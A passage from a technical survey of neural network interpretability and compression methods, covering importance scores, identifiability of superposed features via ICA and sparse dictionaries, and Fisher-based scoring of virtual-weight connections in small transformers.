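With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Below it, the eigenvectors computed from the data mix the informative input with the random ones, so deleting the lowest directions removes knowledge along with noise. When few labels are wrong, deleting nothing works best in this model.

### Does compression remove rare knowledge first?

If averaged scores rank rare mechanisms last, compressed models should lose rare knowledge first. The evidence for this is mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that when medical image classifiers were pruned, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rarer diseases than for common ones. This happened with every pruning method, including random deletion, so averaged importance cannot be the only cause. SNIP, a gradient-based score, protected individual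 classes substantially better than magnitude did. An averaged score may therefore neglect rare classes and still protect them better than a score that uses no data, such as magnitude.

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports a similar order in language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Pruning, quantization and random damage all removed rare answers first. The study concludes that the order depends on what a network has learned rather than on the type of damage. It recommends measuring this loss directly in fields such as medicine, where an uncommon diagnosis may be the one that matters.

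*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found nearly the opposite on PopQA, a test of facts about more and less popular subjects. Compressed models usually kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones, though they still answered more questions about popular subjects correctly.

The last two results may be compatible, because a rare subject can have a common answer. A damaged model that falls back on frequent words would lose rare answers first but could still guess the nationality of an obscure politician. Accuracy on obscure subjects is also already low, so a few lucky guesses make up a large share of it. The formula ps only predicts losses for knowledge that has its own weights. A rare fact that depends mostly on constantly used weights is protected along with them.

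### Averaging only over the tokens that use a mechanism

Averaging over only the tokens on which a mechanism is active can remove the factor p. This is straightforward in a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) score each expert by the size of its output times the weight the router gives it, averaged over the tokens sent to that expert. They warn that using an average over all tokens to choose which experts to delete risks removing those that are rarely active but contribute a lot when they are.

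They compared this score, REAP, with the number of tokens each expert receives and with the summed size of its outputs, which still grows the more the expert is used. The table shows average accuracy on two coding tests after removing half the experts.

| Model | Unpruned | Token count | Summed output size | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8% | 45.2% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0% | 30.8% | 48.7% | 51.5% |
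| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

Frequency alone is clearly a poor guide to importance. The gap between the last two columns is weaker evidence for conditional averaging, because REAP also includes the router's weights and the summed score does not. On a test of software tool use, the summed score did slightly better than REAP for Kimi-K2 (57.3% to 56.4%).

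Conditional averaging does not solve the sampling problem. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and several compressed models scored zero. The method also gives the same score to an expert that handles half of all tokens and one that handles a few in a million, if their effects per use are equal. This protects rarely used experts but somewhat lowers average performance.

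Ordinary layers have no router to select which tokens use a weight. Nearly every weight has some small effect on nearly every token, so averaging a weight's importance over only the tokens that use it requires first deciding how large an effect counts as use.

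## Superposed features and what covariance cannot distinguish

Averages give rarely used mechanisms low scores, but second-moment summaries also lose information about common ones. Many different sets of features produce exactly the same covariance, and collecting more data does not help tell them apart. Researchers still often treat the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, or the singular vectors of a whitened weight matrix, as candidates for the features a layer uses.

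### Three distributions with one covariance

Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each a separate feature. Both follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so each feature is usually weak and occasionally strong. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance is the identity matrix.

Now suppose the network stores the same two features, f₁ and f₂, at 45 degrees to the input axes:

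x₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, x₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Each input still has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the average of x₁x₂ is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the covariance is again the identity. Two independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1 also have this covariance, but the fourth moments differ. A Laplace variable with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 6, so after the rotation E[x₁⁴] is (6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.5, where the middle 6 comes from the term 6f₁²f₂².

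| Inputs | Covariance | E[x₁⁴] | E[x₁²x₂²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace features on the axes | Identity | 6 | 1 |
| Laplace features at 45 degrees | Identity | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian | Identity | 3 | 1 |

In the second row the inputs are uncorrelated but not independent, because a strong f₁ makes both of them large at once.

The fourth moment along a direction at angle θ to one of the Laplace features is 6 − 1.5 sin²(2θ). It is largest along the features themselves, so we can find them by measuring the fourth moment but not the variance, which is 1 in every direction.

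### Three features in a plane

Superposition makes the problem worse. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best way to store three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions is as an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

m₁ = (1, 0), m₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), m₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose each feature is active with strength 1 on 10% of tokens, and no two are ever active together. Then

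A = 0.1(m₁m₁ᵀ + m₂m₂ᵀ + m₃m₃ᵀ) = 0.15 I,

where I is the identity matrix. The three directions add up to zero, so the mean input is zero and centring changes nothing. Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector of A. Software will still return two of them, but the choice depends on rounding or sampling noise.

Even a lucky choice of eigenvectors could not match all the features in superposition, because d inputs give at most d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors and there are more features than that.

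Whitening does not help here either, because it rescales every direction by the same amount, so the whitened decomposition of W is the same as its plain decomposition. For example, compressing W = diag(2, 1) to rank 1 keeps only the output 2x₁. Feature 1 then produces 2, while features 2 and 3 both produce −1, so later layers can no longer distinguish features 2 and 3. If we turn the triangle by 90 degrees, feature 1 produces 0, the same as when no feature is active, while the other two produce −1.73 and 1.73. Both cases have the same activation covariance, compressed matrix and mean squared error (0.15), but the network loses different information in each.

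The third moment does reveal the triangle. Along a direction at angle θ to m₁, it is 0.075 cos(3θ), which peaks at the features' directions of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The fourth moment, which separated the Laplace examples, is 0.1125 in every direction, so it doesn't show where the features are. Which moment is needed therefore depends on the features, which aren't known in advance.

### Independent component analysis

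Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard theory of this problem. It assumes that x = Mf, where the entries of f are independent features, usually called sources, and the columns of M are their directions. If every feature has variance 1, the covariance of x is MMᵀ. Replacing M with MQ, where Q is any rotation or reflection, gives

(MQ)(MQ)ᵀ = MQQᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ.

Covariance therefore determines the directions only up to a rotation or reflection. With 4,096 features in 4,096 dimensions, M has 16.8 million entries. The covariance supplies 8.4 million distinct numbers, and the unknown rotation accounts for the other 8.4 million.

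The usual procedure, described in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), is to whiten x first, which leaves only an orthogonal matrix to find. One can find it by looking for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives this consequence of the central limit theorem as the intuition for the method. In the example above, mixing two Laplace features in equal parts lowers the fourth moment from 6 to 4.5, and mixing 100 of them lowers it to 3.03.

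By a theorem Comon published in 1994, if M is square and invertible, the distribution of x determines M up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (as stated in Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*). Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that rotating a set of independent Gaussian sources with equal variances leaves their whole distribution unchanged, so higher moments can't help determine M in that case.

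Forré also stresses that the sources only have to be non-Gaussian, and that their fourth moments may equal the Gaussian value. For example, a feature that equals √3 on one sixth of tokens, −√3 on another sixth, and 0 on the rest has variance 1 and a fourth moment of 3, the same as a standard Gaussian. A search based on fourth moments could not separate two such features, but sixth moments could distinguish their directions, because the sixth moment is 9 along each feature and 13.5 halfway between them.

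Features in superposition may well meet this condition. Shi and colleagues review a toy model in which independent features with variance 1 can share dimensions only if their fourth moment is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. If a feature is zero when inactive and takes one of two opposite values with equal probability when active, its normalized fourth moment is 1 divided by the fraction of tokens on which it is active. A feature active on 1% of tokens therefore has a normalized fourth moment of 100.

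The assumption that features occur independently is harder to defend, since a feature for French text and a feature for Paris will tend to occur together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, two features that were always active together sometimes collapsed into one direction representing their sum. When this happens, the network does not represent the difference between the two features, so no analysis of its activations can recover it.

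### More features than dimensions

Comon's theorem covers at most as many sources as dimensions. Wang and Seigal extend it to superposition. If no source is Gaussian, the directions can be recovered, however many there are, as long as no two lie on the same line. If exactly one source is Gaussian, the number of directions also matters. In that case, for a layer with 768 dimensions, almost any set of up to 294,528 directions can be recovered, but almost no larger set can.

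The condition about lines matters in practice. Elhage and colleagues found that over a wide range of sparsity levels, their networks stored features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. ICA would treat such a pair as a single source. An analyst who knows that features are never negative could separate the two, but only if they are rarely active together.

Knowing the directions does not always determine the features' values on a given token. Wang and Seigal point out that when sources outnumber dimensions, M has no inverse that would turn x back into f. In the triangle, x = 0 both when all three features are active at equal strength and when none are active. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that no decoder, however powerful, can always separate well-spaced directions.

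All these theorems assume that the distribution of x is known exactly. With real data, higher moments take far more storage than covariance. For 4,096 inputs, a full table of third moments has about 11.5 billion distinct entries, and a table of fourth moments about 11.7 trillion. Measuring moments only along candidate directions avoids the table, but it requires going back to the data, which second-moment methods are designed to discard.

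### Sparse dictionaries

Another way to find the directions is to learn a sparse dictionary. This is a list of directions, usually with more entries than the activation space has dimensions, chosen so that each activation vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, each of which is usually required to be nonnegative.

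The triangle shows how the penalty resolves the ambiguity. A dictionary containing m₁, m₂ and m₃ represents feature 1 with a single weight of 1. Turning the dictionary by 30 degrees still allows exact reconstruction, but feature 1 then needs two weights that sum to 1.73. At 60 degrees, they sum to 2. The covariance is the same in every case, so the preference for the correct dictionary comes from fitting individual tokens.

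In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions under which this should work. If at most K of N features are active at once, their values can be recovered with high probability from M dimensions when M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). With 100,000 features and 50 active at once, K log(N/K) is about 380, so a layer of 4,096 dimensions would be more than enough unless the constant is large. This result assumes the feature directions are known, but under suitable conditions they can also be learned, up to order and scale.

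Finding the best weights for a given token is computationally hard, so most researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that computes the weights with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Klindt and colleagues say this method provably falls short of the best possible recovery. They suggest this may also explain why different models do not always yield the same features.

Even a perfectly optimized dictionary can misrepresent a network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. Suppose a network has one direction for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and a perpendicular direction for digits within such text. If a digit activates both at strength 1, the sparsity penalty, which sums the activations, is 1 + 1 = 2. A single unit-length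 direction halfway between them represents the same activation with a penalty of only 1.41. The dictionary therefore splits the general feature into narrower ones, such as "digits in base64" and "letters in base64", whether or not the network does.

The number of features found also depends on the size of the dictionary. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own entry. Dorrell also tested real sparse autoencoders against the conditions for an optimum. They met the conditions on data like their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them on more distant data.

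### Nonlinearities

A network's nonlinearities can also rule out rotations. Changing the neighbouring weights can undo a rotation only where nothing nonlinear comes in between. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so a general rotation before it changes the result. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, many features lined up with single neurons. As features became sparser, however, neurons increasingly responded to several of them. The neuron axes are therefore worth checking, but features do not always line up with them.

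Researchers who can choose the inputs have a further advantage. Shi and colleagues describe a result for functions of the form Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx), where each σᵢ is an unknown nonlinear function. Under certain conditions, an algorithm can recover the directions vᵢ from noisy outputs at inputs it chooses, even when there are more directions than dimensions.

The second derivative of such a function gives some intuition for this:

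Σ σᵢ″(vᵢᵀx) vᵢvᵢᵀ.

This is a weighted sum of the same matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ at every input, but the coefficients change with x. Many inputs therefore give many different equations for the directions, whereas an average over the inputs gives only one. This guarantee does not carry over directly to most layers of a language model, because far more complicated functions follow them.

### What covariance does identify

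Covariance still shows which directions a layer uses at all. Suppose the triangle lies in a plane in the input space of a layer with 4,096 inputs. A then has two nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the plane containing the features. The other 4,094 directions never occur in the sample, so changing how the weights respond to them does not affect the output. If the layer has 4,096 outputs, each unused direction leaves 4,096 numbers free to vary. Bushnaq and colleagues treat these free numbers as one source of needless complexity in a network's weights. They identify a matching source in the gradients, where later layers don't respond to some directions of a layer's output.

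Covariance can also identify individual features if they are uncorrelated, point in perpendicular directions and have different variances. For example, if two features lie along the two axes and have variances 4 and 1, the covariance is diag(4, 1), and its only eigenvectors lie along those axes. The variances have to differ by more than the sampling noise. With variances of 1.05 and 1, and 10,000 independent tokens, the estimated eigenvectors are often off by 10 degrees or more.

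Centring matters here. Suppose two independent features lie along the coordinate axes and are each active on half the tokens, with strengths 2 and 1. The centred covariance is diag(1, 0.25), whose eigenvectors point along the features. The uncentred matrix A has an off-diagonal entry of 0.5 because both features have positive means, and this tilts its eigenvectors by 17 degrees. Most of the compression methods described so far use the uncentred matrix, which is the right choice for measuring output error but a poor one for finding features.

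A second covariance matrix can supply some of the information the first one lacks. Suppose there are no more features than dimensions, and the same features are uncorrelated in both English text and computer code but differ in their relative variances. Whitening with the English covariance makes the feature directions perpendicular, even if they weren't already. After the same whitening, the code covariance has a different variance along each feature direction, so its eigenvectors are those directions.

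The toy networks offer some evidence of when these conditions might hold. When features were active most of the time, the networks represented only the most important ones, in perpendicular directions, much as principal component analysis would. Elhage and colleagues also found that features that tended to occur together had nearly perpendicular directions, even when the network as a whole used superposition. They suggest that principal component analysis could therefore be justified on a narrow type of text, although they tested this only in toy models.

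### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find a network's features from second moments. They knew networks might use superposition but tested the simpler possibility that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Their method uses activation covariance to whiten a layer and gradient information to choose the remaining rotation.

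The method works backwards from the last layer. In each layer it centres the activations, drops directions with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to variance 1. It then computes the gradient of every feature already found in the next layer with respect to these whitened activations, and averages the outer products of the gradients over the data. The eigenvectors of this average become the layer's new axes. The method drops directions with almost no effect on the next layer and scales the others by the size of their effect. The researchers hoped that each feature in these coordinates would interact with only a few features in the next layer, but had not proved this.

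To test this, they estimated the strength of every connection between features in adjacent layers, then removed connections, weakest first, until performance fell. They compared the results with plain principal component analysis (PCA).

The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. These networks are known to represent numbers as waves of particular frequencies. In the middle layer, 14 of PCA's directions seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 of the new method's. The new method needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feed-forward layer in only three. Its directions were more likely than PCA's to represent a single frequency in only one network.

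The advantage was clearer on five small networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The new method needed fewer connections in every layer of every network. It also found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. In the final layer, this direction scored 0.932 on this distinction, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

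Setting the activation along that direction to its average for the correct group, animals or vehicles, raised one network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is expected because this supplies the correct group, but the result confirms that the network uses the direction. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, so it may also carry other information.

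The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT2-small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions, and PCA found much the same directions. A random sample of the other directions had no clear meaning. With either method, 80 to 95% of the connections could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new method's advantage over PCA was small and noisy. The advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that a gain of that size in GPT2-small would still not have met their goals.

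They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to the method's assumption. The triangle shows how this could make the method fail. Suppose the next layer is the last one analysed and has three ReLU units, each reading one of the three feature directions. The gradients then point along m₁, m₂ and m₃ equally often, so their second-moment matrix is also a multiple of the identity. Activations and gradients both leave the rotation undetermined, even though each unit in the next layer responds to exactly one feature.

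The experiment does not prove that superposition was the cause. The gradient step used only 512,000 tokens for GPT2-small, compared with about 10 million for TinyStories-1M, where the method did better. The features could also fit within the available dimensions but not be perpendicular after whitening, for example because they are correlated. Then no rotation of the whitened activations would line up with all of them.

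## Fisher scores for connections between features

To explain what a network does with its features, we need to know which features affect which others, and even a perfect list of features would not show this. Superposition is a problem here too, because overlapping directions create strong connections between unrelated features. Fisher information can help identify the connections that matter.

### Virtual weights

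Each token in a transformer has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. Suppose one component writes in the direction d, and a later component reads in the direction r. When the first component is active at strength s, it adds s(rᵀd) to the second component's input. The number rᵀd is called a virtual weight. We can compute it by multiplying the network's matrices, though the network doesn't store it, and it is the same for every input.

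Feed-forward neurons usually respond to mixtures of features, so researchers often replace them with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads in one direction and writes in another, so it has virtual weights to and from other components. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) shows that these weights alone can reveal what a feature responds to. For one feature in GPT2-small, the tokens with the largest weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all fragments of European surnames.

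### How superposition creates interference weights

Virtual weights can also be misleading. Olah and colleagues studied toy networks that copy features through a narrow layer. In some of these networks, groups of five features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. An ideal copying circuit would connect each feature only to itself, with weight 1. But the virtual weights are the dot products of the features' directions, which are 1 between a feature and itself, 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours.

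A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes the effect of the unwanted connections when only one feature is active. If feature 1 has strength 1, its own output is 0.69 and the rest are zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so neither appears in the output. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so it appears in the output though it is not in the input. This error matters little if features 1 and 3 rarely occur together, but we can't tell from the weights how often they do.

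In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues also consider comparing each virtual weight with its ideal value, but finding those values would require training all the virtual weights directly.

Large models have plenty of room for interference. Llama 3 8B, for example, predicts more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can construct inputs that activate unusual combinations. A connection that is irrelevant on ordinary text may therefore still matter for security.

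### A small transformer with 331 million connections

Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a context of 1,024 positions, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and four attention heads. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its feed-forward block and computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. Each attention head has its own set of connections.

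| Connections | Number |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, which determine attention | 104.9 million |

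Once the transcoder's errors are added back, the expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly. But training could not set all the expanded model's weights separately. For example, the 16.8 million direct connections from one token to another all come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million entries.

### Effectiveness

The first of Turner and colleagues' two scores, effectiveness, estimates how far the output distribution moves when one deletes a connection. Let a be the vector of the connection's effects on the logits for one token of text, and p the model's output probabilities. Then

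effectiveness = ½E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the entries of a, weighted by p. This is the second-order estimate of the KL divergence, written in terms of logits. It uses a variance because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

If a connection with weight w leads straight to logit j, and its source has activation s, the only nonzero entry of a is sw. The formula becomes

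effectiveness = ½w² E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

This has the same form as the Optimal Brain Damage score, but w is not a parameter of the original network, so editing a single parameter would not delete it. The average does not involve w, so one pass over the text is enough to score every connection of this kind.

Suppose a weight of 3 leads to a token with probability 0.0001, and a weight of 1 leads to a token with probability 0.3. Each time their sources are active at strength 1, the first contributes 0.00045 to the average and the second contributes 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 200 times as effective because its token is much more likely to come next.

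Connections into features need a different calculation. A transcoder feature outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so a score based on gradients is zero for any connection that keeps the feature off. Turner and colleagues instead compute the feature's activation with and without the connection. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the input is 0.3, and one connection contributes −1 to that input, deleting the connection raises the input to 1.3 and turns the feature on.

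The quadratic estimate can still underestimate the importance of connections that suppress a token's logit. Suppose a token has probability 0.0001 and a connection with weight −5 is suppressing it. Deleting the connection causes a KL divergence of 0.014, but the estimate is 0.00125. For a weight of +5, the estimate is the same, but the true divergence is 0.0004.

### Helpfulness and the cost of a sign

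Effectiveness is never negative, so it cannot show whether a connection improves the predictions. For that, Turner and colleagues define helpfulness as the average increase in loss when one deletes the connection. For a connection straight to logit j, deletion changes the loss on one token by exactly

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·yⱼ,

where yⱼ is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

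Suppose a connection adds 1 to a token's logit, raising the token's probability to 0.2. Deleting the connection raises the loss by 0.86 when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.14 when a different token does. If the token comes next 20% of the time, as the model predicts, deletion raises the loss by 0.065 on average, so the connection is helpful. If it comes next only 10% of the time, deletion lowers the loss by 0.035 on average, so the connection is harmful. The connection's effectiveness, averaged over the same uses, is 0.08 in both cases.

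Expanding the formula to second order shows how the two scores are related:

helpfulness ≈ E[sw(yⱼ − pⱼ)] + effectiveness.

The first term is positive if the connection pushes the prediction in the direction of the model's average error, and negative if it pushes the other way. Training can leave some virtual weights with a large negative first term, because they share the same underlying matrices and improving one can make others worse. If w were an ordinary parameter, the first term would be zero at a minimum of the loss, since E[s(yⱼ − pⱼ)] is the gradient for w with its sign reversed, and no connection could then be harmful to second order.

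Measuring the sign takes a lot of data because a connection's gains and losses on different tokens nearly cancel. If the weight is 0.01 instead of 1, and the following token occurs as often as predicted, the change in loss has an average of about 0.000008 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The average is two standard errors from zero only after about a million uses. If the source token makes up one in a thousand tokens, a million uses require a billion tokens of text.

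With the exact formula, this calculation takes little compute for connections that lead to logits. Each of the other 210 million connections would need a separate run with that connection removed. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness only for selected connections and random samples, using 1 billion tokens for the samples.

### From "IN" to "utions"

Turner and colleagues examined how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" has to follow "IN". "E" is not the top-scoring token on any of the model's three paths to the output. The top token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the feed-forward path. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three.

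The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", but that pair never occurs in the training data, so yⱼ in the formula for the change in loss is always zero for this connection. Because the weight is positive, deleting it lowers the loss every time "IN" occurs, though only slightly, since other paths already make "utions" very unlikely. The connection's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN".

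Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The next few are also plausible upper-case continuations. Effectiveness separates the connections much more sharply than size does. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the highest.

The largest weights can be misleading, as they are for a feature that activates on newlines in code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but a second set of position inputs, which arrives through attention, almost cancels them. The most effective inputs are mostly negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Attention raises the feature's activation on newlines and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep it off except on newlines.

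Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those connections down the ranking, but harmful connections still rank highly.

### Results for the whole model

Turner and colleagues then removed connections from the whole model, least effective first. Removing 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. Effectiveness was a much better guide than weight size to which connections to remove, except for negative weights from features to logits. This exception may arise because effectiveness underrates suppression, but the experiment did not test that.

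In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful connections were mixed in the middle of the range, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss.

This pattern fits the formula for helpfulness. When w is small, the first term usually dominates because it is proportional to w, while effectiveness is proportional to w². The sign of helpfulness then depends on small errors in the model's predictions, which can be in either direction. Effectiveness matters more when a connection has a large effect, and training is also more likely to correct the large errors.

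In a larger random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and about 13% had no measured effect. A small positive average can be noise, but tens of percent of the connections were helpful by more than the statistical uncertainty. The positive values added up to about 13 times the negative ones in magnitude.

Helpfulness is also concentrated in a small share of connections. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of them account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.43% of 331 million is about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate also adds up the effects of deleting connections separately, which is unreliable when many are deleted at once. When Turner and colleagues kept only the most effective 1% of connections, they badly damaged the model's performance.

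### Scores based on coactivation

Earlier work used cheaper scores that do not look at the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often its two features are active together. If the source has activation aₛ and the target has activation aₜ, their two scores are

expected residual attribution = V·E[aₛ·1(aₜ > 0)],

target-weighted expected residual attribution = V·E[aₛaₜ]/E[aₜ],

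where 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The average E[aₛaₜ] is an uncentred second moment, like the entries of the activation covariance A, but between features that can be in different layers. The target-weighted version gives more weight to strong activations, because weak ones often have no clear meaning.

Suppose a source and two targets are each active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1. The first target is always active together with the source, and the weight between them is 0.1. The second is active independently of the source, so both are active on one token in 10,000, and the weight between them is 5. The target-weighted scores are 0.1 × 0.01/0.01 = 0.1 and 5 × 0.0001/0.01 = 0.05. The connection with the smaller weight ranks higher because its features are active together more often.

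Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a feature in an 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to apparently unrelated features, but the connections with the highest target-weighted scores mostly made sense. In a broader sample of weights, a significant proportion of even the largest positive ones connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. This suggests interference, although those tokens could have lacked the text where the connections matter.

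Both scores fail for inhibitory connections. If a connection with a weight of −5 always turns its target off, the two features are never active together, so both scores are zero even though the connection has an important effect. Ameisen and colleagues add that some extremely small virtual weights get high target-weighted scores, so the score does more than filter out interference.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that such scores depend on the dataset. Their method keeps only virtual weights that are far larger than the rest, then runs the model to check that the proposed input tokens activate the feature. This needs no large dataset, but it cannot check the tokens that a feature promotes at the output, so it could not catch errors like the one with "utions".

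Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness and expected attribution gave quite similar results in their model, and they advise readers not to make much of the change. Effectiveness has the advantage of measuring whether a connection's effect reaches the output, but it is harder to compute in a large model, where the coactivation scores may still be useful.

### Learning which connections to keep

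All these methods score each connection separately. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead use gradient descent to learn a ranking that keeps the loss low however many connections remain. They tested it on a version of the toy model by Olah and colleagues, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Keeping only the highest-ranked connections worked far better with the learned ranking than with either coactivation score. At some levels of pruning, the loss was lower than for the intact model, which is consistent with the ranking removing harmful interference. They did not test Fisher effectiveness, and nobody has shown that the advantage extends to virtual weights in a language model.

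Another option is to limit the connections while training the transcoder. The online post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a way to learn which virtual weights to keep, including negative ones. In a test on the six-layer model Pythia-70M, many features and connections were understandable, but a large share of the features never activated, and reconstruction errors were high. The post's author doubts that the result gives much more insight than looking at the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries.

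### Why the remaining connections are hard to read

Turner and colleagues chose a tiny model so that they could measure accurately, and their two scores do not scale easily to the largest models. Effectiveness also describes the model only near its current outputs, unlike the local learning coefficient, which can account for losses that are flat to second order. But they doubt that a better score would help much. Tens of percent of the connections seem to be helpful, and pruning by effectiveness can already reduce the model to about that fraction before the loss gets worse.

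They see the choice of components as the more serious problem. Some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too. Even tokens, whose meaning is clear, may be the wrong units for describing the computation. Suppose the model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end words can come before any of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Describing this token by token takes a million connections, and a score that works correctly would keep them all. With one component for each group, the description would need only one connection and 2,000 numbers to record which group each token belongs to.

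## Grouping weights into mechanisms

If tokens, neurons and attention heads are the wrong units for describing a network, we need a way to find better ones. One option is to group weights into mechanisms by examining what the network uses on each input before averaging across inputs. This takes more computation than computing a single averaged matrix, but it can separate mechanisms that the average merges.

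### A Fisher matrix for each example

The Fisher matrix F is the average of a matrix F(x) over inputs x. Suppose a model has two weights, and its predictions depend only on w₁ + w₂ for half the inputs and only on w₁ − w₂ for the other half. Up to scale, every F(x) has 1/2 on its diagonal, with 1/2 off the diagonal for the first group and −1/2 for the second, so the average is half the identity matrix. A model that used only w₁ on half its inputs and only w₂ on the rest would have the same average, although its F(x) matrices would be different.

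Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, introduced a method called NPEFF that keeps the individual matrices and looks for parts they share. For example i it fits

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every cᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Each hⱼ is a direction in weight space that all examples share, and cᵢⱼ measures how strongly example i depends on it. In the model above, two components would be enough, and each input would need only one of them. An input can also have several positive coefficients, which matters when several mechanisms contribute to one prediction. Gradient clustering, an earlier method, assigns each input to a single group.

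A full matrix for every example would be too large to store, so Matena and Raffel store each one as a short list of gradient vectors. They use random projections to shrink each vector to about 8,000 or 16,000 numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between vectors. They also scale all the matrices to the same magnitude, since a few examples with very large gradients would otherwise dominate the fit.

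Matena and Raffel tested NPEFF on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. One component responded most strongly to trivia questions about the year someone died. Human judges found a common theme in the top examples of 90% of the trivia components, compared with 1% of random groups of examples. To check that the model used the components' directions, Matena and Raffel moved its weights along them. Across four tasks, this changed the predictions on a component's top examples 12 to 45 times as much as on random examples, measured by KL divergence.

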